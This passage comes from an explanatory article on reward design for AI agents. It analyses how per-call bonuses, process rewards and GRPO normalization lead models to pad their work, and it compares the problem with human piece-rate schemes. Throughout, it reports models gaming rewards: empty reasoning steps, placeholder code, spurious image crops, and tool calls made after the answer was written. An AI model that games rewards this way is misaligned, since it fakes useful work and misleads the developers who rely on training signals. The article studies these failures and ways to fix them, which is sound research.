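With a limit of 40 critical steps, an orchestrator working alone would run out of steps, while one that divided the job would finish. The limit therefore encourages parallel work even after the bonus ends. But it does not penalize padding, because the ten idle subagents leave the count of critical steps at 32.

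### What the parallel term measures

Moonshot's descriptions of the parallel term differ. The technical report and the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, call it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents. The K2.6 help page instead lists "True parallelism achieved". A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), describes it as a reward for "genuine speedup over a serial baseline".

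The difference matters because an instantiation reward is a per-action bonus, which idle subagents can earn. A reward for speed might prevent this, depending on the baseline. Idle subagents gain nothing if the baseline is a separate attempt by a single agent, but they make the speed-up look larger if it is the total number of steps in the same attempt. In the table above, adding the ten idle subagents raises total steps divided by critical steps from 1.7 to 2.3.

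*Parason* (2026) trains a model to split its own reasoning into parallel branches, and its training includes a reward of the second kind. This reward compares the longest path through the reasoning with the total length. Padding can raise the reward, but a cap limits how much.

The label in the technical report is probably the most reliable guide to Kimi K2.5, since it appears beside the formula and fits the explanation of spurious parallelism. Moonshot has not published the exact formula for the term, the starting weights or the schedule on which they fade. Zhang concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce the method. Moonshot names the same training method alongside its newer K3 Swarm model on another help page, *Agent Swarm*.

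Moonshot has also not published a comparison with a permanent bonus, so its results cannot show whether fading the bonus out helped. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0 with subagents and 72.7 without them, and it finished up to 4.5 times faster with them. This supports using subagents, but both scores come from the same trained model, so they don't test the bonus. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. The bonus could explain this, but so could the limit on critical steps or Moonshot's choice of training tasks that are hard to finish in sequence.

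Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained a small orchestrator with a permanent bonus for parallel work. It earned 0.5 for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round, compared with 1 for a right answer, so five calls over four rounds were enough. More calls didn't increase the bonus and could exceed a cost budget, which lowered the reward. The orchestrator averaged 70.5 per cent on eight tests, compared with 66.5 per cent for a version that had to make its calls one at a time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus either, but it suggests that a small, capped bonus can stay in place without ruining performance.

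The same experiments show that a bonus may not be enough to start the behaviour. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the initial training on worked examples, most of the model's early attempts contained calls that did not run, and the model gradually shifted to answering directly despite the bonus.

### A process reward that kept rising as results fell

Clearer evidence for fading comes from an October 2026 study of video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The model was given four types of task: choosing shots, ordering them, deciding where each should start and end, and a longer job called Fine Cut, which involves adding sound and transitions. The training tasks came from 43 films and the 81 test tasks from six others.

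A second language model scored every turn the editing model took. This was a process reward for the quality of each turn, not a flat bonus for each call. The training software compared each score with those for the same turn in other attempts at the task, giving

A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

The orchestrator therefore earned nothing merely for taking an extra turn, whereas extra steps did earn reward in Gao and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Because λ multiplies the process advantage after normalization, reducing λ also reduces that advantage's effect.

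All the training runs lasted 50 updates. In one, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30, and remained there. The results, with scores from 0 to 1, were:

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
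| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Faded process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward continued to rise after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The editing model kept gathering evidence and often reached its limit before submitting an edit. Zhao, Cao and Hu suggest that the scoring model rewarded useful habits, such as inspecting the footage and reconsidering a decision, and that the editing model eventually overused them. So padding can appear even when a reward is based on the quality of each action rather than the number of actions.

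The faded reward beat the fixed one on all four types of task. Its lead over training on the outcome alone was much narrower, at 0.034 overall, and about 0.030 of that came from Fine Cut. Attempts at Fine Cut are long and mix good turns with bad ones, so a single reward at the end gives the model little guidance about which turns to repeat. The model did slightly better at choosing shots and at deciding where they start and end when trained without a process reward.

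The two runs with a process reward differed in both the amount and the timing of that reward. A fixed weight of 0.1 might also have prevented the collapse, so the comparison does not prove that the timing made the difference. Zhao, Cao and Hu tested each trained model four times, but repeated tests of one model can't show how much a second training run would have differed.

### Learning the tools before the task

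A developer can also end a reward abruptly. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (April 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on images, rotate and flip them, and draw lines or points on them. For the first 200 training steps, they rewarded correct tool use and a valid format, but not answers to the original questions. For example, if they had turned a page upside down, the model earned the reward by turning it back. For the next 200 steps, they rewarded only right answers and a valid format. The model could still use the tools but earned nothing directly for using them.

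They compared this with three single-stage methods. One rewarded only answers, another added the DeepEyes bonus throughout, and the last combined the answer reward with the same detailed tool rewards throughout. The first column of results below is for questions about scanned documents, most of them rotated or flipped, and the second is for a visual search test. The last column is a simple average of the scores on all 11 tests:

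| Training | Rotated documents | VisualProbe | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Answers, with permanent DeepEyes bonus | 71.1 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
| Answers and tool rewards together | 58.1 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
| Tool rewards first, then answers | 77.3 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

The permanent bonus helped with rotated documents but lowered the average slightly, because the model did worse on several other tests. Dong and colleagues found that the model often wrote its answer before calling a tool, so the call could earn the bonus without affecting the answer.

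The detailed tool rewards did worst on average when the model received them alongside the answer reward, and best when they came first. Most of the two-stage model's gain over the model trained only on answers came from two tests, the rotated documents and a set of shrunken infographics. On the other nine, its average lead was 1.4 points.

This comparison supports teaching the tools first, but it is weaker evidence for stopping the tool rewards afterward, because the run with both rewards differed from the two-stage run from the first step. If the single-stage runs lasted only 200 steps, the two-stage model also had twice as much training. A fairer test of stopping would give two models the same first stage and then keep the tool rewards for only one of them. The video-editing study came closer, because both process-reward runs used the same weight for the first 20 updates.

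### Habits that remain

Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a measure of progress, leaves the best strategy unchanged throughout training. A fading bonus changes the best strategy at first and restores it only at the end. By then the model has learned habits under the old reward, and it may not lose the useless ones.

The video-editing model kept many of them. After 20 updates with no process reward, it still made 99.5 tool calls per attempt, nearly twice as many as the model trained on the outcome alone. It viewed about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84. It explicitly corrected itself in 36 per cent of its turns, compared with 25 per cent under the fixed reward and 19 per cent under the outcome reward.

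Some of this probably helped with Fine Cut. On the other three types of task, the faded and outcome-only models had almost the same average scores, 0.568 and 0.559. The outcome reward did not penalize calls, so it did little to discourage useless ones unless they used up time needed to finish the edit. Ending a bonus removes the reward for padding but does not penalize padding that the model has already learned.

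A bonus can also be intended to create a habit that lasts after the bonus ends. In the second stage of Dong and colleagues' training, the model typically called tools more often, although it no longer received a bonus for doing so. Calls that rotate a page upright help the model answer correctly, so the outcome reward can sustain them.

Moonshot found a similar effect with penalties for length. Models trained under a strict token limit often kept their reasoning short later, even when they had room to think longer about a hard problem. Moonshot therefore switched the limit on and off repeatedly during training, which cut answer length by 25 to 30 per cent with little effect on accuracy. Developers could alternate a per-action bonus in the same way, though Moonshot tested only the length limit.

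### When to end the bonus

In the earlier example, the orchestrator succeeded on 50 per cent of tasks alone and 40 per cent with subagents. If practice raises its success rate with subagents to 70 per cent, the outcome reward alone favours using them and the bonus can end. If the bonus ends when that rate has reached only 45 per cent, training will push the orchestrator back towards working alone. But the longer the bonus lasts after the rate passes 50 per cent, the more time the orchestrator has to learn padding.

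Zhao, Cao and Hu first saw the outcome reward decline in the run with a fixed weight, then set the process reward to reach zero at about the point where the decline had begun. Another developer might need a failed run to find the right point, which could change with the model or the tasks. Zhang found no theory of when to end a bonus for orchestration, and suggests tying the schedule to a measurable sign of learning, as Proof-of-Use does, instead of the number of training steps.

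A developer could judge more directly when to reduce a per-action bonus by testing whether the action helps yet. The developer could occasionally run the same tasks with the action available and with it disabled, and reduce the bonus once the model does better with the action available. The extra attempts would take more computation, and an average could hide differences between tasks, since an orchestrator may need subagents for a broad search but not for a short calculation. Moonshot's limit on tokens accounts for such differences by applying only to problems that the model already solves often enough.

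## Paying only for calls that helped, and charging for the rest

An agent can overuse its tools even if it never received a bonus for calling them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded only right answers. During training, a seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8.

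Some developers have responded by penalizing calls. A penalty on every call discourages useful calls along with useless ones, so newer methods test whether a call helped before setting its reward.

### Overuse without a bonus

Zeng and colleagues needed an upper bound on reasonable use to judge whether 6.8 calls were too many. They took each model after training on worked examples but before reinforcement learning, and sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem. For each problem, they found the most calls used in any correct attempt, then averaged these maximums over all the problems. If correct attempts at a problem used 1, 2 or 5 calls, that problem counted as 5.

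This bound is fairly generous, yet models of three sizes all exceeded it. The extra calls may still have been useful, because reinforcement learning also taught the models to solve problems they had previously failed, and those problems may need more calls than the bound allows.

Zeng and colleagues explain the growth with a simple condition. Let p₁ be the chance of a right answer with a call, p₀ the chance without one, R the reward for a right answer and c the charge for the call. Calling the tool pays if

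p₁ − p₀ > c / R

With no charge, the right-hand side is zero, so a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only one in ten thousand.

The same condition explains why training on outcomes alone can have the opposite effect. An outcome reward discourages calls that lower the chance of a right answer. In *ToolVision*, the model had to write code to operate its visual tools, and the code could fail or return something misleading. When the model was trained on outcomes alone, its calls fell to zero while the reward kept rising.

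Overuse can also reduce accuracy. Zeng and colleagues gave 16 existing models a set of grade-school problems and, for each model, picked out the ones it solved at least half the time without a tool. On these easy problems, models that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning called the interpreter 1.42 times on average and were 3.3 percentage points less accurate with the tool than without it. The true drop is probably smaller, because the researchers seem to have chosen the easy problems by the same scores they used as the baseline, and a score that was high partly by luck tends to fall on a second try.

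### A charge for every call

The most direct remedy is a flat charge. Zeng and colleagues continued training their models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.05 for each call, and −1 for a wrong answer. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time without a tool then gains from one call only if the call raises that figure above about 92.3 per cent. The results, in per cent except for the last column, were:

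| Model and reward | Grade-school problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, right answers only | 92.3 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 5.1 |
| 7 billion, with charge | 92.4 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 1.7 |
| 32 billion parameters, right answers only | 94.1 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| 32 billion, with charge | 94.9 | 59.2 | 53.3 | 1.1 |

Calls fell by more than half and accuracy hardly changed. AIME is a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's loss of 4.2 points in 2024 is little more than one problem. This is good evidence that most of the calls were unnecessary, but only for a code interpreter used on mathematics. A model can often do a calculation itself, but it cannot work out a fact it never learned.

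Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, had earlier proposed a reward for reaching the answer with few calls. Their method, called OTC, assumes that each question has a minimum number of calls with which a given model can answer it. In one version, the reward for a right answer is multiplied by

cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where m is the number of calls and c sets how quickly the reward falls. If c is 2, a right answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.71 with one, 0.5 with two and 0.31 with four. The first call costs the most, so the formula pushes hardest towards using no tool at all.

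The version for GRPO compares each rollout with the fewest calls in any correct rollout of the same question. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this target changes as the model does. If every correct rollout makes five calls, the target is five, even if fewer might be enough. If one rollout guesses the answer correctly without searching, the target drops to zero, and correct rollouts that searched get less reward than the one that guessed.

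OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3 per cent, and Wang, Qian and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of other methods. They also report that "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by the number of calls, rose by up to 215.4 per cent. That ratio can rise even when an agent gives fewer right answers. An agent that goes from 60 right answers with 100 calls to 50 with 25 calls raises its score from 0.6 to 2.

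Later experiments found different effects of OTC on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) compared it with a rival method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy, by 14.2 per cent in one case. The comparison allowed at most one call per question, so the only possible saving was to make no call. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against evidence such as charts, and adding an OTC-style term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two tests, while calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim. The test prompt encouraged tool use, which probably left more needless calls for the term to remove.

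A reward based on the number of calls can be right on average but wrong for a particular question. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) argues that such rewards lead a model to cut calls whether or not it needs them, which lowers its accuracy.

### Allowances and labelled questions

One way to protect useful calls is to penalize only those beyond an allowance. Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to write the tool calls that a request required. Under mild penalties, the models added extra calls as a hedge, because redundant calls still received a small reward. To discourage this, the researchers multiplied most of the reward by the expected number of calls divided by the actual number whenever the model made too many. If a request needs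 two calls and the model makes four, including the right two, its reward drops from 1 to 0.56. Like the precision term in the chemistry experiments, this method requires a reference solution.

*Synthesize and Reward* also sets its allowance from a reference solution, with some slack. It counts calls instead of steps, so it does not treat three simultaneous calls as two too many. ToolVision applies a penalty of 0.05 for each call beyond six, which needs no reference solution but leaves the first six calls unpenalized on every question.

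*ToolVision* combines this charge with a bonus on questions where tools help the model. Before reinforcement learning, its developers had the model attempt each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made eight more attempts with tools available. They then set the bonus for a correct answer that used a tool without errors:

- 0.5 if at least two of the eight attempts succeeded with a tool and at most one succeeded without calling any;
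- 0.2 if exactly one attempt succeeded with a tool;
- nothing on questions that the model usually, but not always, answered correctly without tools.

The selective bonus excluded questions the model always solved without tools, and hard questions on which tools brought no clear benefit. A second model received a bonus of 0.2 on every question instead. It scored lower on all nine tests, including V*, which tests small details in photographs, where it scored 77.0 per cent against 85.9 for the model with selective bonuses. It also performed more pointless operations, such as displaying the image again unchanged. The bonuses also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of targeting.

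The labels apply to whole questions rather than individual calls, so on a question labelled as needing a tool, a model can still earn the bonus by cropping the wrong region and then answering correctly. The labels also stay fixed while the model improves, so a question may still carry a bonus after the model has learned to answer it without a tool.

### Two questions about each call

In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) test individual calls while training a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text. Their method, CounterCredit, tries to trace an improvement in the answer to a particular crop, just as Safelite could trace a broken windshield to its installer. It checks whether the model needed the crop and whether it used what the crop showed.

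The software answers both questions by returning to the moment just before the call, with all the earlier reasoning in place. It then measures the probability that the model gives to the right option in three situations:

- the model must answer immediately, without the crop;
- the model makes the call and receives the real crop;
- the model makes the same call but receives a patch of the same size from a random part of the image. The software does this three times and takes the average.

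Call these probabilities U_now, U_real and U_rand. The two gains are

D = U_real − U_now

E = U_real − U_rand

D measures whether the call improved on answering at once, and E measures whether the improvement came from the content of the crop. The credit for the call is the smaller of the two:

q = min(D, E)

Peng and colleagues give four examples from the model before reinforcement learning:

| Type of call | U_now | U_real | U_rand | D | E | Credit q |
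|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and used | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Needed, but not used | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.23 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Used, but not needed | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.78 |

In the first example, the question was which side of a dog a shopping cart stood on, and the crop showed the cart clearly. In the second, the model became more confident after receiving any image, and random patches helped more than the real crop. The average of D and E in the second example is 0.08, so a rule based on the average could have rewarded the call. Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one test from making up for failure on the other.

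### Cashback and rent

A call passes if its credit exceeds 0.05 and the final answer is right. (For questions without options, the software uses a different probability score and a different threshold.) Peng and colleagues call the payment for such a call cashback, and the charge for every other call rent. The total price added to the outcome reward is

P = min{0.7, 0.5 × Σ(q − 0.05)} − 0.05 × (number of calls that did not pass)

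where the sum covers only the calls that passed. The call about the shopping cart earns 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.05) = 0.215. If the same rollout also made two useless calls, its total reward would be 1 + 0.215 − 0.10 = 1.115. The cap of 0.7 limits what a rollout can earn from many useful calls.

A right answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one, whatever the calls add or subtract. The model can make at most six calls, so the lowest reward for a right answer is 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.7, when all six are useless. A wrong answer earns no cashback, so its highest reward is 0, when the model makes no calls. The gap is therefore at least 0.7. The guarantee holds whenever the rent multiplied by the maximum number of calls is below 1. For an agent that may take 100 actions, the rent would have to be below 0.01 per action.

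The rent also offsets chance errors in credit caused by the random patches. Suppose a worthless crop's measured credit is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half. Without rent, the crop earns 0.025 when its credit is too high and nothing when it is too low, an average of 0.0125. With rent, the average is −0.0125. At the settings that Peng and colleagues chose, useless calls lose reward on average as long as fewer than about 9.5 per cent of them pass by chance. They estimated this rate at about 2.5 per cent before reinforcement learning began, though it could change as the model changes.

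### Fewer useless calls and more right answers

Peng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples from Mini-o3. After that, only 10 to 12 per cent of its calls were both needed and used. An outcome reward would have credited every call in a successful rollout, even though about two thirds of those calls were neither needed nor used.

They then trained copies of this model on the same 16,000 questions under different rewards. A spurious call is one whose credit does not exceed 0.05. The first three columns of results give the percentage of right answers, and the last two describe calls on V*:

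| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Calls per question | Spurious calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 71.7 | 70.4 | 61.6 | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Right answers only | 80.1 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Cashback if used (E alone) | 82.2 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Cashback if needed (D alone) | 84.3 | 76.5 | 72.5 | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Both tests, no cashback | 81.2 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 1.35 | 62.2% |
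| Both tests, no rent | 85.9 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 2.70 | 48.7% |
| CounterCredit | 89.5 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 1.78 | 31.4% |

CounterCredit beat the outcome reward by 6.3 to 9.4 points with almost the same number of calls, so the improvement came from better calls, not from a change in their number. Rent alone made the model call less often but only slightly more accurate than the outcome reward did. Cashback alone produced more of the accuracy gain but did not change the number of calls.

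Applying the penalty for calls only to right answers, as Zeng and colleagues did with their flat penalty, worked less well here. Calls rose to 2.27 per question, and 44.1 per cent of them were spurious. The full method scored between 88.5 and 90.1 per cent on V* in three training runs, so its lead over the outcome reward is unlikely to be due to chance, although each alternative had only one run.

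On the two HR-Bench tests, 35.1 and 36.3 per cent of CounterCredit's calls were still spurious. Existing agents did worse, with DeepEyes at 82 to 87 per cent across the three tests, in line with the earlier audit in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. The PyVision model, whose reward included a linear bonus for each program, made about three calls per question, of which 55 to 64 per cent were spurious. These agents differ in their tools and training data, so comparing their rates does not isolate the effect of each bonus.

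A model trained on two tests should do well when the same tests measure its calls, so Peng and colleagues also stopped each model at its first call and asked for an answer with and without the crop. On V*, CounterCredit's accuracy was 78.5 per cent without the crop, 85.3 per cent with it and 74.3 per cent with a random patch. For the model rewarded only for right answers, the real crop lowered accuracy from 77.5 to 76.4 per cent. These results support the claim that CounterCredit taught the model to use its crops. CounterCredit's lead over the outcome reward was also largest, at 15.8 points, on the third of questions with the smallest targets, where a close-up should matter most.

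### How GRPO removes the size of a price

Peng and colleagues also tried including the per-call penalty in the outcome reward and training with ordinary GRPO. The model's calls fell to 0.78 per question, and its accuracy on V* fell to 62.8 per cent, from 71.7 before reinforcement learning. The penalty was still only 0.05 per call, but GRPO had changed how much it affected training.

Suppose every rollout in a group is right, none of the calls earns cashback, and rollout i makes nᵢ calls at a rent of ρ each. Its reward is 1 − ρnᵢ. The difference from the group average is −ρ(nᵢ − n̄), where n̄ is the average number of calls, and the standard deviation of the rewards is ρ × std(n). Dividing one by the other gives

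Aᵢ = −(nᵢ − n̄) / std(n)

The rent has cancelled out. A bonus cancels in the same way, with the sign reversed. Take four correct rollouts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 calls. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1 per call. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which changes the figures to 1.16 and 0.39 but not the result. Many programs also add a tiny constant to the denominator, so a bonus small enough to be comparable with that constant would lose influence.)

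When a group contains both right and wrong answers, most of the standard deviation comes from the outcome, so the per-call penalty affects the advantage much less than when every answer is right. In a group of eight with seven right answers, the standard deviation of the outcome is about 0.35, so an extra useless call lowers the advantage by about 0.14. If all eight are right, and seven rollouts make one useless call while the other makes two, the extra call lowers that rollout's advantage by about 2.8 relative to the others, or 20 times as much. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only right answers, so the pressure to cut calls can grow even if the per-call penalty stays the same.

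Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, describe the difficulty when rollouts in a group differ in accuracy, as their calculation assumes. A small charge has almost no effect beside those differences, while a large one suppresses calls that the model needs. When the rollouts are equally accurate, even a very small charge determines the whole update. Zeng and colleagues avoided that case because their training method drops questions that every rollout answers correctly, which may be one reason their flat charge did so little damage.

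The repair in CounterCredit is to calculate the two parts of the advantage separately:

A = (O − Ō) / max{std(O), 0.15} + (P − P̄)

O is the outcome, P is the penalty, and a bar marks the group average. GRPO's division applies only to the outcome, so the penalty keeps its original scale. Four correct rollouts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 useless calls get advantages of 0.075, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.075, and doubling the penalty per useless call doubles these numbers. If no rollout is correct, the software drops the penalty, because the model would otherwise learn only to make fewer calls on questions it cannot yet answer.

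Yan and colleagues had also separated accuracy from efficiency, and compared the number of calls only among correct rollouts. But they still divided the efficiency part by its standard deviation. If a group has two correct rollouts, the one with fewer calls gets +1 for efficiency and the other gets −1, whether they differ by one call or by nine. The developer can still adjust the overall strength of the efficiency part with a separate weight. In one comparison, their method cut the rate of tool use from 98 per cent to 2 per cent, and accuracy rose. With so little use, the tools can have contributed very little to the right answers.

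Ordinary GRPO may have failed in Peng and colleagues' experiment for another reason. The repaired version also sets a minimum of 0.15 for the standard deviation of the outcome, which the ordinary version lacked. The cancellation follows from algebra and doesn't depend on the experiment.

### Known answers and one tool

Testing a call takes five extra probability calculations, one for answering immediately, one for the real crop and three for random patches. With about 2,200 calls to test at each training step, CounterCredit took 1.28 times as long as ordinary training on outcomes. The finished model runs no tests, so they don't slow it down for users.

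The tests also need a known right answer, which most of the mathematics and image questions in these experiments have. But a long report or a computer program can be right in many forms, so the probability of one reference version would be a poor measure of whether a call had helped.

CounterCredit works only with cropping, because a random patch of the same image is a natural replacement for a crop. Search results and program outputs need different replacements. Ma and colleagues' Proof-of-Use swapped cited search results for text on an unrelated topic. That might also work in CounterCredit, but nobody has tried it.

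Some useful calls may fail the tests. A model that is already fairly sure of an answer might crop the image to check it, and CounterCredit penalizes that check even if it would occasionally catch a mistake. Two crops might each reveal half of what the model needs, so neither helps much alone. Peng and colleagues did not test whether discouraging these checks makes a model less reliable on unfamiliar images, or whether longer training would teach it to pass the tests without using the crops.

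## When a per-action bonus makes padding pay

Most per-action bonuses are cruder than CounterCredit's and depend only on how many calls the agent makes. A developer can still predict whether such a bonus would reward padding, by comparing how much one more call adds to the bonus with how it changes the chance of success.

### One more call

Let pₙ be the agent's chance of success when it makes n calls, with a reward of 1 for success. Let b(n) be the bonus for n calls and k any charge for making another. If the agent receives the bonus whether or not it succeeds, one more call raises the expected reward when

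[b(n + 1) − b(n)] + (pₙ₊₁ − pₙ) > k

The first part is the extra bonus and the second is the change in the expected task reward. A useful call can meet this condition without any bonus because it raises the chance of success. Padding is rewarded when a call meets the condition without raising the chance of success.

If the agent receives the bonus only when it succeeds, a failure costs it the bonus as well, and the condition becomes

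pₙ₊₁ × (1 + b(n + 1)) − pₙ × (1 + b(n)) > k

Take an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time with three calls and 79 per cent with four. The fourth call does slight harm, perhaps by adding irrelevant text for the model to read. With no charge and a bonus of 0.05 per call, the expected rewards are:

| Bonus | Three calls | Four calls | The fourth call pays if success stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
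| None | 0.80 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 0.05 per call, always | 0.95 | 0.99 | 75% |
| 0.05 per call, only on success | 0.92 | 0.948 | 76.7% |
| 0.05 per call, only on success, for at most three calls | 0.92 | 0.9085 | 80% |

Giving the bonus only when the agent succeeds reduces the gain from the fourth call from 0.04 to 0.028. The agent would still gain from making the call even if it lowered its success rate to 77 per cent.

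The cap removes the gain, because the fourth call adds no bonus and puts the first three bonuses at risk. A fourth call that raised success to 81 per cent would still increase the expected reward, from 0.92 to 0.9315. But a cap of three does not discourage padding on questions that need fewer than three calls. On a question that needs one call, a second call that lowers success from 80 to 79 per cent raises the expected reward from 0.84 to 0.869.

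The same calculation gives the point at which a fading bonus stops encouraging padding. If the agent receives the bonus only on success and there is no cap, the fourth call no longer pays once the bonus drops below about 0.013 per call. A call that does no harm pays at any bonus above zero, so only a complete fade removes the incentive for it. (Under GRPO's normalization, even a bonus below the threshold can favour padding.)

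A single bonus of 0.1 for a right answer with at least one call gives a different pattern. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time without a tool, and each useless call lowers that by one percentage point. Its average reward is 0.80 with no call. One useless call raises this to 0.79 × 1.1 = 0.869, but a second lowers it to 0.858. The agent does best with exactly one useless call, which matches the one placeholder block per question that Hong, Zhao and colleagues observed in their pilot. Making that call would still increase the average reward unless it cut the success rate below about 73 per cent.

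Requiring success also weakens the bonus on tasks the model usually fails. For an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten, a harmless extra call adds 0.05 to the expected reward under the unconditional bonus but only 0.005 under the conditional one. So the requirement that limits padding also removes most of the incentive to practise with a tool the model can't yet use well.

### How much padding a check must catch

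Suppose a padded call is otherwise harmless and a check detects it with probability q. A detected call earns no bonus and incurs a charge of c. Padding then pays only if

(1 − q) × b > q × c

where b is the bonus for the call. This is the same as q < b / (b + c). With a bonus of 0.05, the check has to do the following:

- if it only withholds the bonus (c = 0), it must catch every padded call, since any that slip through are pure gain;
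- if the charge is 0.05, it must catch at least half;
- if the charge is 0.45, it must catch at least one in ten.

A larger penalty can therefore make up for less frequent checks, but it also applies to any useful call that a check mistakes for padding.

Peng and colleagues prove a condition of the same form for CounterCredit, and it sets a limit of 9.5 per cent on the share of useless calls that can pass by chance. The limit is strict because the rent, 0.05, is small compared with the largest possible cashback for one crop, 0.475.

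The probability of detection also differs between kinds of padding. For example, Wells Fargo's minimum balance excluded empty accounts but not accounts with simulated funding. If a check can't detect a kind of padding, q is zero and no charge, however large, will discourage it.

### The cases compared

The cases differ in how easily people or models could add whatever the scheme rewarded, and in how well anyone tested the repair:

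| Case | What the scheme rewarded | What it left unmeasured | What happened | Repair and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safelite | Each piece of glass fitted | Faults that did not show up quickly | Output per worker rose 44% | Installers redid faulty work unpaid; effect on defects unknown |
| Big Foot and Small Parts | Each piece made | Waste, surplus stock, ease of changing products | High costs, resistance to new products | Time rates or gain-sharing, with reorganized production; profits rose |
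| Fujian factories | Units above a target | Defects | Output up 16%; defect rate 1.6% instead of 1.2% | None tried |
| Shenzhen data entry | Each questionnaire | Errors on unchecked days | Errors rose slightly under loose checks | Closer checks with fines; errors fell slightly |
| Tree planting | Each tree | Soundness of the planting | Output up 23%, probably with some loss of quality | Fixed wages on hard ground; effect not measured |
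| Wells Fargo | Accounts sold, against a quota | Whether customers wanted them | Unwanted and unauthorized accounts | No sales quotas, pay partly tied to use; effect unclear |
| Software sales | Sales, at rates that rose within the quarter | Price and timing | Discounts cost 6–8% of revenue | None tried |
| Token rankings | Tokens used | Value of the work | Trivial tasks | Meta and Amazon dropped the tracking |
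| Mathematics steps | The answer, plus the sum of step scores | Whether a step advanced the solution | Empty steps; accuracy fell to 11.2% | Clip and Delta; 31.4% |
| Chemistry agent | Share of the listed calls made | Extra calls and the answer | 18.3 calls where 3.2 were needed | F1, which penalizes extra calls; about 3 calls |
| Image cropping | A right answer, with a bonus for any crop | Whether the crop affected the answer | 82–87% of DeepEyes's crops were spurious | Cashback for useful crops, rent for others; 31–36% in another model |
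| Code for images | A right answer, with a bonus for any code | Whether the code did anything | One block of placeholder comments | Worked examples and no bonus; working code |
| Search agents | Format and a right answer | Use of the search results | Reasoning that sometimes ignored the results | Citations and spot checks; higher accuracy |
| Subagents | The result, creating subagents, finished subtasks | Whether dividing the task helped | A risk of needless subagents | Fading bonuses; no comparison published |
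| Video editing | The result, plus a score for each turn | Progress towards a finished edit | 165.8 calls per attempt | Fading reward; 99.5 calls and better edits |
| Mathematics with Python | Right answers only | Number of calls | 5.1 calls per problem | Charge of 0.05 per call; 1.7 calls |

Padding appeared where a person or model could add the rewarded unit at will. Bankers could open another account for a relative, and the mathematics model could always write another heading. The Fujian workers and the Shenzhen students could only process the units in front of them, so the risk was careless work. In the last row, there was no bonus, but the lack of any charge was enough to cause overuse.

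The evidence for the repairs is stronger in the agent rows because developers could retrain the same model under a different reward, as in the mathematics, chemistry and video-editing experiments. Among the company cases, only the Shenzhen experiment compared two levels of checking under the same pay scheme. Big Foot and Wells Fargo changed too many other things around the same time to isolate the effect of the repairs.

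### Repairs for workers and for agents

Safelite made installers redo their faulty work, and the reward for Cui and colleagues' bug-fixing agents worked much the same way. An agent that broke a test and then fixed it only earned back what it had lost. Both rules depend on tracing a fault to whoever caused it. This was easy when one installer fitted each windshield or tests ran after every edit, but it was not easy at Small Parts.

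The spot check in Proof-of-Use corresponds to inspection with fines. The precision term in the chemistry reward is closer to a full inspection because it covers every call.

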